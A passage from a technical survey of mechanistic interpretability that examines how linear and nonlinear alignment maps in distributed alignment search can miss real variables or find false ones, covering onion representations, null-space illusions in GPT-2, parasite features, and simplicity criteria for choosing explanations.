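Half of the proof for unrestricted maps still works. That half needs a coordinate that identifies the input, and almost any direction provides one. Two different states have the same coordinate along a direction only if the direction is perpendicular to their difference. With countably many inputs, the set of such directions has zero volume. After a random rotation, each coordinate therefore identifies the input with probability one, and a lookup rule can map that coordinate to the value of any variable.

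The other half fails because it relies on choosing a hidden state freely for each new combination of base and source. Under a linear map, $P$ determines all these states at once. For example, if we swap a block in both directions between two inputs, the two new states must add up to the same vector as the two original ones, which an unrestricted map doesn't require.

Restricting the map to linear functions also greatly reduces the number of free choices. In a layer of 16 units, 48 numbers determine a four-dimensional subspace, whereas the unrestricted construction requires a separate choice for every pair of different inputs. But determining a 512-dimensional subspace of a 1,024-unit layer takes 262,144 numbers, so linear maps are much less restrictive in large networks, and spurious matches remain possible.

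### Swapping coordinates and reading values

Requiring the alignment map to be linear restricts which coordinates a researcher may swap, but not the rule for reading a variable's value from them. In DAS, the researcher doesn't have to state that rule, because the method evaluates only the network's output.

Suppose the first layer of an equality network only copies the four input bits. Aligning $E_1$ with the first two units gives an IIA of 1 in any such network that solves the task, because the intervention replaces the whole first pair. But $E_1$ is 1 if the two units are equal, which is a nonlinear function of them, and the layer hasn't compared them yet. A linear map can therefore align a variable with a layer that contains only the information needed to compute it.

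A smaller block makes the test stricter. For example, suppose a layer stores two bits as $(x_1,x_2)$ and we want to test whether a single direction encodes their equality. The direction $(1,-1)$ is a plausible candidate because $x_1-x_2$ is 0 for equal bits and 1 or −1 for unequal ones. Copying this coordinate from the source $(0,1)$ into the base $(0,0)$ gives the state $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. No input produces this state, so the test's result depends on how later layers process it.

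Here are three rules that later layers might use to answer "unequal". All three are right on all four inputs.

- Difference rule: $|x_1-x_2|>\tfrac12$.
- Sum rule: $s-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)>\tfrac12$, where $s=x_1+x_2$.
- Rounding rule: exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is above 0.6.

For the state $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the difference rule gives "unequal", as the source requires, and the other two give "equal". The table shows the IIA over all 16 pairs of base and source.

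| Rule in later layers | Swapping along $(1,-1)$ | Swapping along $(1,1)$ | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounding | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1 |

With the rounding rule, no rotation gives a single direction that works. Copying the coordinate along $(\cos t,\sin t)$ from (0,1) into (0,0) gives the state $(\sin t\cos t,\ \sin^2 t)$. The first number never exceeds ½, so the answer is "unequal" only if $\sin^2 t>0.6$. Similarly, the source (1,0) requires $\cos^2 t>0.6$, and the two conditions can't both hold. The linear test correctly rejects the alignment, because a network with this rule rounds each bit separately before comparing them.

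The nonlinear map in the last column leaves $x_2$ unchanged when $x_1\le\tfrac12$ and replaces it with $1-x_2$ otherwise, so its second coordinate is 0 for equal pairs and 1 for unequal ones. Swapping that coordinate keeps the base's $x_1$ and sets $x_2$ so that the pair is equal or unequal, as in the source. The result is always one of the four real states. Any network that answers correctly will pass, because the map itself computes whether the two values are equal. The linear maps show differences between the three networks that this map does not.

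### Evidence for linear encoding

One plausible reason to expect linear encodings is that a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations below it, so it can easily read a variable that lies along one direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of language models that use linear maps for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness, syntax and several other subjects. They point out that all this work assumes linear maps can find the relevant structure if it is there.

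The successes support a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks encode some variables linearly. A researcher who rejects an algorithm because no linear map fits it relies on a stronger version, that the network would have encoded that algorithm's variables linearly if it used them.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, treat linearity as a matter of degree. If a network encodes the shape of red and blue circles and squares linearly, changing a circle to a square should change its activations in the same direction for both colours. Their measure, $\alpha$, is the cosine of the angle between the two changes in activations, so it equals 1 if the directions are identical. In the two-bit layer above, $x_1$ has $\alpha=1$, because changing it from 0 to 1 always adds $(1,0)$. Equality has $\alpha=-1$ when $x_1$ takes the place of colour, because going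 from an unequal pair to an equal one adds $(0,-1)$ if $x_1=0$ and $(0,1)$ if $x_1=1$.

For a two-layer network without nonlinear units, and under some symmetry assumptions, they derive the value that $\alpha$ approaches during training:

$$\alpha_\infty=\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}.$$

Here $\nu_x$ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape alone, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the target outputs. If either ratio is 0, the encoding is perfectly linear, as earlier theories predicted. If both are ¼, $\alpha$ is 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, and no single direction for shape is exactly right for both colours.

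Yang and colleagues also prove that two common nonlinear functions, including ReLU, lower $\alpha$ in infinitely wide networks. They report evidence of the same effect in the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. In an image network they trained themselves, $\alpha$ levelled off well below 1. These results make approximately linear encodings unsurprising, but give little reason to expect exactly linear ones.

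### Circles and helices

Several well-known counterexamples are compatible with linear maps. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders to break activations down into sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and then grouped vectors with similar directions. In both models, they found the days of the week arranged in order around one circle and the months around another. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to calculate with days and months.

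Suppose day $k$ lies at $(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7})$, with Monday as day 0. If we copy only the first coordinate from Thursday into Monday, we get $(-0.90,\,0)$, halfway between Thursday and Friday. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday. The circle therefore requires a two-dimensional block, but the map can still be linear. Engels and colleagues agree that their features are linear in this sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

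Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), which found that language models represent numbers on a helix. The same applies to this finding, because an ordinary helix fits into three dimensions and a linear map can move it as a block.

Other evidence of nonlinearity depends on which variable the researcher looks for. Li and colleagues (2023) found that a GPT model trained on the board game Othello represented the board nonlinearly, but Nanda and colleagues (2023) found linear representations of board positions. Such results needn't conflict. For example, a layer that stores $x_1$ and whether $x_1=x_2$ has a direction for equality but none for $x_2$.

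### Onion representations

Gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single hidden state as they go, provide a clearer exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to read and then repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. They first used DAS to search for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, then for one for each pair of neighbouring positions. Both searches failed in the smallest networks, even though those networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly.

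The researchers then looked at the gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, which suggested that the networks store each position at a different magnitude. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the state for the sequence $a,c,b$ would be

$$h=e_a+0.1\,e_c+0.01\,e_b,$$

where $e_a$ is the vector for token $a$. The largest term determines the first output. The network then receives that output as its next input and removes the corresponding vector, so that $c$ becomes the largest term. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network peels off one layer at a time. All positions share the same directions, so no linear subspace contains only the second token.

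To replace a token at position $j$, the researchers added the difference between the new and old tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. The table gives the accuracy of each kind of intervention by the number of units in the hidden state.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
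| Linear, neighbouring pairs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Greater flexibility probably doesn't explain the onion intervention's success. For 64 units it has 2,176 learned parameters, while a rotation has 2,016 free parameters even before DAS assigns coordinates to positions. When the researchers replaced the exponential scale with one that changed by a fixed amount per position, accuracy fell to 21%. The onion intervention does have one advantage, since the researcher specifies which token to remove. DAS can work in networks this small, since it succeeded in control networks that didn't receive their own outputs as inputs and so couldn't peel off layers.

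In the largest networks, linear and onion interventions both work well, even though they locate the tokens in different coordinates. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the gates of large networks also close in sequence, which the onion intervention can approximate closely enough. A high score for a linear map therefore doesn't rule out a nonlinear account of the same network.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. An onion representation only works if the network retrieves the items in a fixed order, and the researchers didn't test whether transformers learn such representations. They argue transformers might, because language models also have to fit a very large number of features into comparatively few dimensions.

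Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state that no pretrained large language model is known to realise a causal variable nonlinearly. They keep this statement in a version that cites research from 2026, and none of the findings above contradicts it. The circles and helices fit into linear subspaces, and the onion representations come from small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence of nonlinear encoding, including White and colleagues' (2021) finding that nonlinear probes recover syntax from language models better than linear ones. But a probe can recover information that the model doesn't use. The lack of a known example is still only weak evidence for linearity, because few researchers have used interventions to look for nonlinear variables.

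### Why a linear method can't test linearity

A linear map may score low because the network's encoding is nonlinear, even if the proposed algorithm is right. The 64-unit recurrent network repeated 97% of sequences correctly, but someone who assumed its encoding was linear would have concluded from the score of 0.00 that it doesn't store individual tokens.

High scores show that a linear map fits the variables found, but a search restricted to linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. We would therefore expect to find many linearly encoded variables whether networks encode everything linearly or only some things.

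Csordás and colleagues made progress because they had evidence from outside the alignment. The gates suggested one nonlinear encoding, and the researchers could test it with a map that had little freedom to fit anything else. Independent evidence can support linear maps too. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables in language models with linear maps alone and used those variables to predict how the models would behave on variants of a task. A correct prediction is evidence that the map has found something the model uses, but only for the variables in question.

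## False matches that survive the linear restriction

Linear maps can miss a variable that a network encodes nonlinearly, and they can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. To pass an interchange test, the activation along a direction has to differ between base and source, and changing it has to change the output. Different parts of the direction can meet these two conditions, so a linear map can combine a part that differs between inputs but has no effect on the output with a part that has an effect but doesn't normally differ.

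### A patch through an idle unit

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a linear network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. An input $x$ gives the hidden state $(x,0,x)$, and the output is $y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so only unit 3 seems to carry $x$ through the network.

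Suppose we copy the coordinate along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run on $x'$ into a run on $x$. With angle brackets for the dot product, the result is

$$h'=h_b+\langle v,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,v=\Big(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\Big),\qquad y=2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2}+x=x'.$$

The output is now $x'$, although unit 3 still contains $x$. The patch takes the difference between the two inputs from unit 1 and uses it to move unit 2 away from 0. If we copy units 1 and 2 in full instead, the state is $(x',0,x)$ and the output stays at $x$. Makelov and colleagues call the direction of unit 1 causally disconnected, the direction of unit 2 dormant, and the patch's apparent success an interpretability illusion.

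A unit vector $v$ passes the test for all inputs exactly when $(v_1+v_3)(2v_2+v_3)=1$. Unit 3 is one of infinitely many unit vectors that satisfy this equation. The table shows some of them, with base $x=1$ and source $x'=5$.

| Direction | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$, unit 3 | $(1,0,5)$ | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, units 1 and 2 | $(3,2,1)$ | 5 |
| $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, the line on which all real states lie | $(5,0,5)$ | 5 |
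| $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$, the direction that the output weights read | $(1,\,1.6,\,1.8)$ | 5 |
| $(1,0,0)$, unit 1 | $(5,0,1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,1,0)$, unit 2 | $(1,0,1)$ | 1 |

The algorithm is the same in the first four rows, since the network copies its input, but each row puts the variable in a different place. So the linear restriction doesn't make the location unique even in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ takes the role of unit 3, and the other two axes become a disconnected and a dormant direction. They think the distinction is better founded in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from components with different functions.

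### The same pattern in GPT-2

Their main example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. As in the experiments with Pythia, each prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names, and the model has to continue with the other. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between tokens, MLP layers process each token separately, and both add their outputs to the residual stream. Wang and colleagues (2023) had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute very little.

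This MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the directions perpendicular to them form its row space. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name signal in the hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured the percentage by which a patch lowers the log-odds of the correct name over the repeated one, where 100% means the two names are equally probable on average.

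| What the patch copies | Decrease in log-odds | Answers that switch to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that three of the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

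The results in the first four rows resemble those from the toy network. Copying one direction has a substantial effect, while copying the whole layer has none. Most of the direction's effect depends on a part that can't influence the output. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that didn't occur in training, so the direction wasn't merely fitted to particular names. Blocks of 100 dimensions gave slightly stronger effects of the same kind.

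In the most informative control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect, although random weights contain no learned information about names. They argue that the layer receives the name signal from the residual stream, so its hidden units vary with that signal whether or not the layer does anything useful. Because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank, some combination of hidden units can also write the signal back. They therefore expect such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream.

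The direction in the residual stream has better support. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to is about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal also write to it. Both pieces of evidence rely on already knowing a good deal about the circuit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern for facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Without the direction's null-space part the effect disappeared, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to $W_{\text{out}}$, works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored, as Hase and colleagues (2023) had observed. In layers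 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by interventions along a single direction, and these interventions also failed without their null-space part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the layer contained the original fact.

### Whether using the null space is an error

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these directions needn't be perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. In the toy network, all real states lie along $(1,0,1)$, so half of their variation is in the disconnected unit 1. A good description of a network's representation may therefore include null-space directions.

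They also argue that the row-space check rejects the direction of unit 3, which Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The row-space part of $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. Using this vector in place of $v$ in the patching formula keeps only 20% of the effect, so the output for $x=1$ and $x'=5$ is 1.8 instead of 5. By the same calculation, the supposedly illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ keeps 40%, more than the supposedly genuine one.

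These percentages depend on using a vector shorter than unit length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the direction of the row-space part, which is equivalent to rescaling the vector to unit length. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss, but in this network it eliminates the loss. The output depends on only one direction, $(0,2,1)$, so patching along it copies the whole output, and both candidates pass. In the toy network, the check can't expose the illusion with either version of the calculation. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions and a patch along one of them copies only part of the layer's contribution.

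A second disagreement is about how to measure success. Wu and colleagues think an IIA of 4.2% looks like a failure to find any relevant structure, even though GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. Their own scores were similar, about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. They add that a large relative decrease in log-odds can mean little. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half but the model's answer stays the same.

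This example doesn't describe the GPT-2 result very well. The correct name is typically about 33 times as probable as the repeated one, and a 46.7% decrease in the logarithm of this ratio lowers it to about 6.5. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three patches of this size would reliably change the answer. Still, a researcher who used IIA would have rejected the MLP direction, so the name task shows a false match only under a more lenient measure.

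The factual directions worked more often, but Makelov and colleagues trained each one on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and probably wouldn't generalise to other facts. The two sides are closer on this point than their papers' titles suggest. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Geiger, who had co-written the reply, is also an author of that version.

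Both groups locate the name signal in the residual stream. They disagree about what would follow if a patch that relies on the null space had a high IIA. Makelov and colleagues think it would still matter whether the network ordinarily uses the pathway. They admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and argue from plausibility. It would be surprising, they argue, if the MLP layers contained two signals that cancel exactly in layer after layer, and the result with random weights suggests that linear algebra alone can produce the effect. Wu and colleagues would treat the patch as a discovery about the network. They compare the toy network to the formula $x-x+x$, which copies its input in two different ways. On their view, a network can have several correct explanations that place the same variable in different locations, so denying that the patch is an illusion means giving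 up the claim that the correct explanation is unique.

### A gender neuron that controls verbs

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader class of false matches, in which neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. They start by imagining a language model that correctly continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". They then add a neuron whose value is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one.

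An absurd algorithm might use a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model already has a direction that controls verb number. Suppose a positive reading along this direction makes the verb plural, and the reading is −0.6 for both "the man" and "the woman". We patch from "the woman" into "the man" along the direction halfway between the gender neuron and the number direction. The gender readings differ by 2, and the patch adds half of that difference to both the gender and number readings. The number reading rises to 0.4, so the model outputs "are". Gender then appears to control verb number, although the gender neuron isn't connected to anything.

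Sutter, Yao and colleagues call a direction discriminative if, for a threshold $\delta_d>0$, the reading is above $\delta_d$ for every input with some property and below $-\delta_d$ for every other input. A steering direction controls an output, so that the network behaves one way whenever the reading is above a threshold $\delta_s$ and the other way whenever it is below $-\delta_s$. An alignment map finds a parasite feature when it treats a discriminative direction and a causally independent steering direction as a single variable.

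This definition leaves "causally independent" partly informal. Sutter, Yao and colleagues say that two directions should generally qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, or if moving along one doesn't affect how the other steers. They don't consider either condition necessary. Calling a feature parasitic therefore requires knowing something about the network beyond the map's score.

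### What a linear map needs

The patch in the thought experiment adds to the number reading only half the difference in gender. If the number reading were −3, it would rise to −2 and the verb would stay singular. A more general linear map can amplify the difference, because it can read along one vector and write along another. For a variable with one coordinate, the intervention is

$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\,h_s-h_b\rangle\,w,\qquad \langle r,w\rangle=1.$$

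A rotation has to use the same unit vector for $r$ and $w$, but an invertible matrix allows $r$ to be the gender direction $d$ while $w=d+3s$, where $s$ is the number direction and is perpendicular to $d$. Copying from "the woman" into "the man" then raises the number reading by 6, from −3 to 3, and the verb becomes plural.

Amplification has a cost if gender readings vary within each gender, because the map amplifies that variation as well and may change the verb when it shouldn't. Let $m$ be the largest absolute reading along the steering direction, $\gamma$ the smallest distance of any such reading's absolute value from the threshold $\delta_s$, and $\sigma$ the largest difference in gender reading between two inputs of the same class. The map has to move the steering reading by more than $m+\delta_s$ when the classes differ, which they do by more than $2\delta_d$ along the discriminative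 direction. It may move the reading by less than $\gamma$ when the classes are the same. Some degree of amplification does both if

$$\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}>\frac{m+\delta_s}{2\delta_d}.$$

This is the main condition of the theorem that Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove for invertible linear maps. The two directions also mustn't be parallel. A rotation can't amplify, so their theorem for rotations requires the classes to be much further apart:

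$$\delta_d>m+\delta_s,\qquad \sigma+\sigma_s<2\gamma,$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the largest difference within a class along the steering direction. (The printed proof for rotations subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which moves the output the wrong way. Adding them repairs the proof.)

The theorems also need an assumption that the paper doesn't list. As with the theorem for unrestricted maps, agreement is perfect only if the network solves the task. In the proofs, copying between two inputs of the same class leaves the network's output unchanged, which matches the algorithm only if the network was already giving the algorithm's answer. In the gender example, a normal model continues "The woman next to the counter" with "is", and copying from another feminine subject doesn't change that, although the algorithm requires "are". If half the subjects are feminine, the construction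 has an IIA of 0.75.

### Experiments on agreement and addition

Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested whether training finds such features by comparing rotations with slightly more flexible maps. These maps rotate the activations, then apply an invertible linear function, with three additional adjustable parameters, to the first two coordinates. They then exchanged only the first coordinate of the result. All interventions took place in the residual stream.

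The agreement experiment used Pythia with one billion parameters and sentences like those in the thought experiment, but without an added neuron. The researchers trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. Since many continuations are grammatical, they measured how much the intervention raised the log-odds of the intended verb form and reported no IIA. The more flexible maps had strong effects in many layers, and rotations had weaker ones. In Qwen2-1.5b, the largest increases in log-odds were 2.83 for the flexible maps and 2.03 for rotations, which multiply the odds by about 17 and 8. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did slightly better, at 2.53 against 2.46. Restricting the map to rotations therefore may not prevent parasite features, although even a large change in the odds doesn't always change which verb form is more probable.

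Nobody would seriously propose that algorithm, so the addition experiment is a better test of whether parasite features can mislead researchers. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit additions. In a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues (2025) had suggested that the model might use a variable for whether to carry a one, but rotations had failed to locate it. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained the maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000. Rotations failed again, but the flexible maps reached high accuracy and did best in layer 20.

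The same kind of map could also make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy each time. With a change of 7, for example, removing the carry turns 91 into 84, which no reasonable algorithm for addition does. The high score for a change of 10 is therefore poor evidence for a carry variable, though a researcher could easily have reported it as the discovery of one. However, this control alone doesn't prove that the variable is spurious.

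The geometry of the map supports the suspicion. The researchers moved test prompts to points across the plane formed by the map's first two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry lay at opposite ends of one diagonal. Moving a prompt towards either end of the other diagonal changed its answer by +10 or −10. A simplified example shows how the map uses this arrangement. Suppose sums with a carry lie at $(1,-1)$, sums without one lie at $(-1,1)$, and the change in the answer depends on the total of the two coordinates, which is 0 for all real inputs. Copying only the first coordinate of a sum with a carry into a sum without one gives $(1,1)$ and raises the answer by 10, while copying both coordinates gives $(1,-1)$ and leaves the answer the same.

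For comparison, the researchers trained a map for ordinary agreement between subject and verb. With this map, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In another experiment, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding". A map could make the topic (food or entertainment) control the judgement, raising the odds of the intended answer by a factor of about 37 on sentences with new words.

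### Checks and what they can miss

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for variables in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no signal at that token can bypass the intervention, and removing the null-space part of any direction found elsewhere. Neither precaution excludes parasite features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues intervened in the residual stream in both of their main experiments, and their discriminative directions need not lie in a null space, since a model may well use the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she" later in the sentence. They regard the earlier illusion as the special case in which the discriminative direction is disconnected and the steering direction is silent on real data.

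Looking for activations that the network never produces by itself is another possible test, but it does not reliably identify false matches. It should detect an illusion that relies on a dormant direction, since such a direction becomes active only under intervention. But a steering direction for verb number is active in ordinary sentences, and a parasite feature may produce activations that other inputs produce naturally. Unusual activations are also too common to single out false matches. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that three popular methods, including DAS, move activations away from their natural distribution, as measured by the earth mover's distance, which is how far one would have to shift one cloud of points to turn it into another. Even patching unit 3 of the toy network produces $(1,0,5)$, a state that no input produces.

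Copying a larger block is a more promising check. In the toy network, the illusory effect disappears if we copy all of units 1 and 2, and in GPT-2 it disappears if we copy the whole MLP layer. The parasitic carry also has no effect when we set both coordinates to their source values. A variable that the network really uses should normally still have an effect when we copy the larger block. The check will miss a parasite feature if the steering direction differs between the classes in the test data, for example because most of the feminine subjects are plural. It can also wrongly reject a real variable if another part of the block cancels its effect.

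Sutter, Yao and colleagues treat perpendicular discriminative and steering directions as a sign of parasitism, though parasitism can occur without it. The angle is also hard to interpret after a map that isn't a rotation, because a suitable linear map can make any two non-parallel directions perpendicular. Whether real inputs lie in the regions that change the output is a better criterion because it doesn't depend on the angle.

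They also removed the plane that the carry map had found. Llama's accuracy on additions fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random planes. The difference is more than twice the reported spread of 0.13 points for random planes, so the model may use the plane slightly, but it clearly doesn't depend on it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so a model may use a variable even if removing it does little harm. The check also doesn't work for the agreement task, because the model never follows the gender rule.

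If these checks expose a parasite feature, they rule out only that alignment, and the proposed algorithm may still be right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that Llama could represent the carry nonlinearly. An alignment can also be the only one that fits and still be parasitic, so a unique match wouldn't be enough to show that the network uses the variable.

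## Choosing the simplest explanation

When several explanations pass the same tests, simplicity is an obvious tie-breaker. It also rules out some useless explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that every network has at least one exact explanation of its answer to an input, which is the full record of the computation. The record proves that the network gives that answer, but it is too long to be useful. An explanation that uses an algorithm has three parts that can be simple or complex: the circuit, the algorithm and the alignment map. Simplifying one can complicate another.

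### Three kinds of minimality

Consider again the network for AND whose two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The algorithm that copies both inputs and combines them with AND fails under the identity map and passes under a rotation. But we could also keep the identity map and change the algorithm to

$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\quad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,\quad C=[h_1+h_2>1.8].$$

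This passes every interchange intervention, because it is the network itself. A researcher who cares only about a simple map can therefore always offer the network as its own explanation. A researcher who cares only about a short algorithm, and allows any map, ends up at the other extreme. By the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, the shortest algorithm for the task will then fit any network that meets the theorem's assumptions. (The shortest one of all goes from input to answer in a single step and has no variables to test, so one has to fix the level of detail first.)

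The smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output can leave out a unit that the correct alignment needs. Suppose a network copies a bit $x$ into two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and outputs 1 if $h_1+h_2>\tfrac12$. Either unit reproduces the output when the other is set to 0, so there are two smallest circuits with one unit each. Suppose we align the algorithm's copy of $x$ with $h_1$ alone, then swap its value from the source input $x=0$ into a run on the base input $x=1$. The algorithm outputs 0, but the network still has $h_2=1$ and outputs 1. If we can only swap whole units, we have to swap both to get an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

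### The sparsest circuit

Méloux and colleagues considered choosing the sparsest circuit, but report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments. One reason is that the same circuit can have several valid interpretations. The circuit with 24 valid interpretations was among the 12 sparsest in its network. They also ask whether one additional node is enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. It seems a weak reason, especially since counting connections instead of nodes may change the ranking.

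How sparse a circuit can be also depends on the inputs. In the handwritten equality network, the sparsest of the four circuits considered earlier omits $k_3$ and $k_4$, which is harmless on binary inputs. But if the objects are real numbers, and the first pair differs by 0.5 and the second by 0.3, the full network correctly outputs "yes" and this circuit outputs "no". Preferring sparsity would also have allowed the algorithm with the variables $P$ and $Q$, which the full network rules out.

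It is more useful to assume that a network is minimal than to prefer minimal circuits within it. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) assumes that every unit has a distinct effect on the output, which rules out networks with duplicate units. It combines this assumption with regularity conditions to recover a network's internal operations.

### The shortest algorithm

The standard measure of how simple an object is, independent of any particular statistical model, is its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ there is a number $c$ such that

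$$|K_U(A)-K_V(A)|\le c\quad\text{for every object }A.$$

The constant $c$ hardly matters for very long objects, but the algorithms that researchers propose for networks often have only a few steps, so $c$ can easily be larger than any difference in $K$ between them. $K$ is also uncomputable, as *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) notes, so researchers have to use a substitute.

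For logical formulas, the number of gates is a natural stand-in. Here are three of the formulas for XOR that Méloux and colleagues found in one network:

$$F_1=\neg(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_1\vee x_2),\qquad F_2=\neg\big((x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg(x_1\vee x_2)\big),\qquad F_3=F_2\wedge(x_1\vee x_2).$$

| Formula | Gates if we have AND, OR and NOT | Gates if we have AND and NOR |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | 4 | 5 |
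| $F_2$ | 5 | 3 |
| $F_3$ | 7 | 6 |

With AND and NOR, $F_2$ is the NOR of an AND and a NOR. $F_1$ becomes longer because each negation in it requires a NOR gate with the same value at both inputs. So $F_2$ is simpler in this language, although $F_1$ is simpler in the other.

This reversal does no harm, because $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the same algorithm with its values labelled differently. If we give each algorithm the labelling that needs the fewest gates, the algorithm behind $F_1$ and $F_2$ takes four gates with AND, OR and NOT, and three with AND and NOR. The algorithm behind $F_3$ takes six in both languages, because with AND, OR and NOT we can save a gate by writing $F_1$ in place of $F_2$ inside it. The first algorithm is therefore shorter in both languages. But the choice of language can also reverse the order of two different algorithms. One solution to the hierarchical equality task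 uses three equality tests. On binary inputs, another solution adds up the four digits and checks whether the total is even. The second solution is shorter if the language can add a list of numbers in one step, because it then takes only two steps. It is longer if the language has only two-input gates, including equality, because the last binary digit of the total already takes three gates and the other digits take more. An unrestricted alignment map can fit both algorithms to a network that represents different inputs differently, and the choice of language would then determine which algorithm we select.

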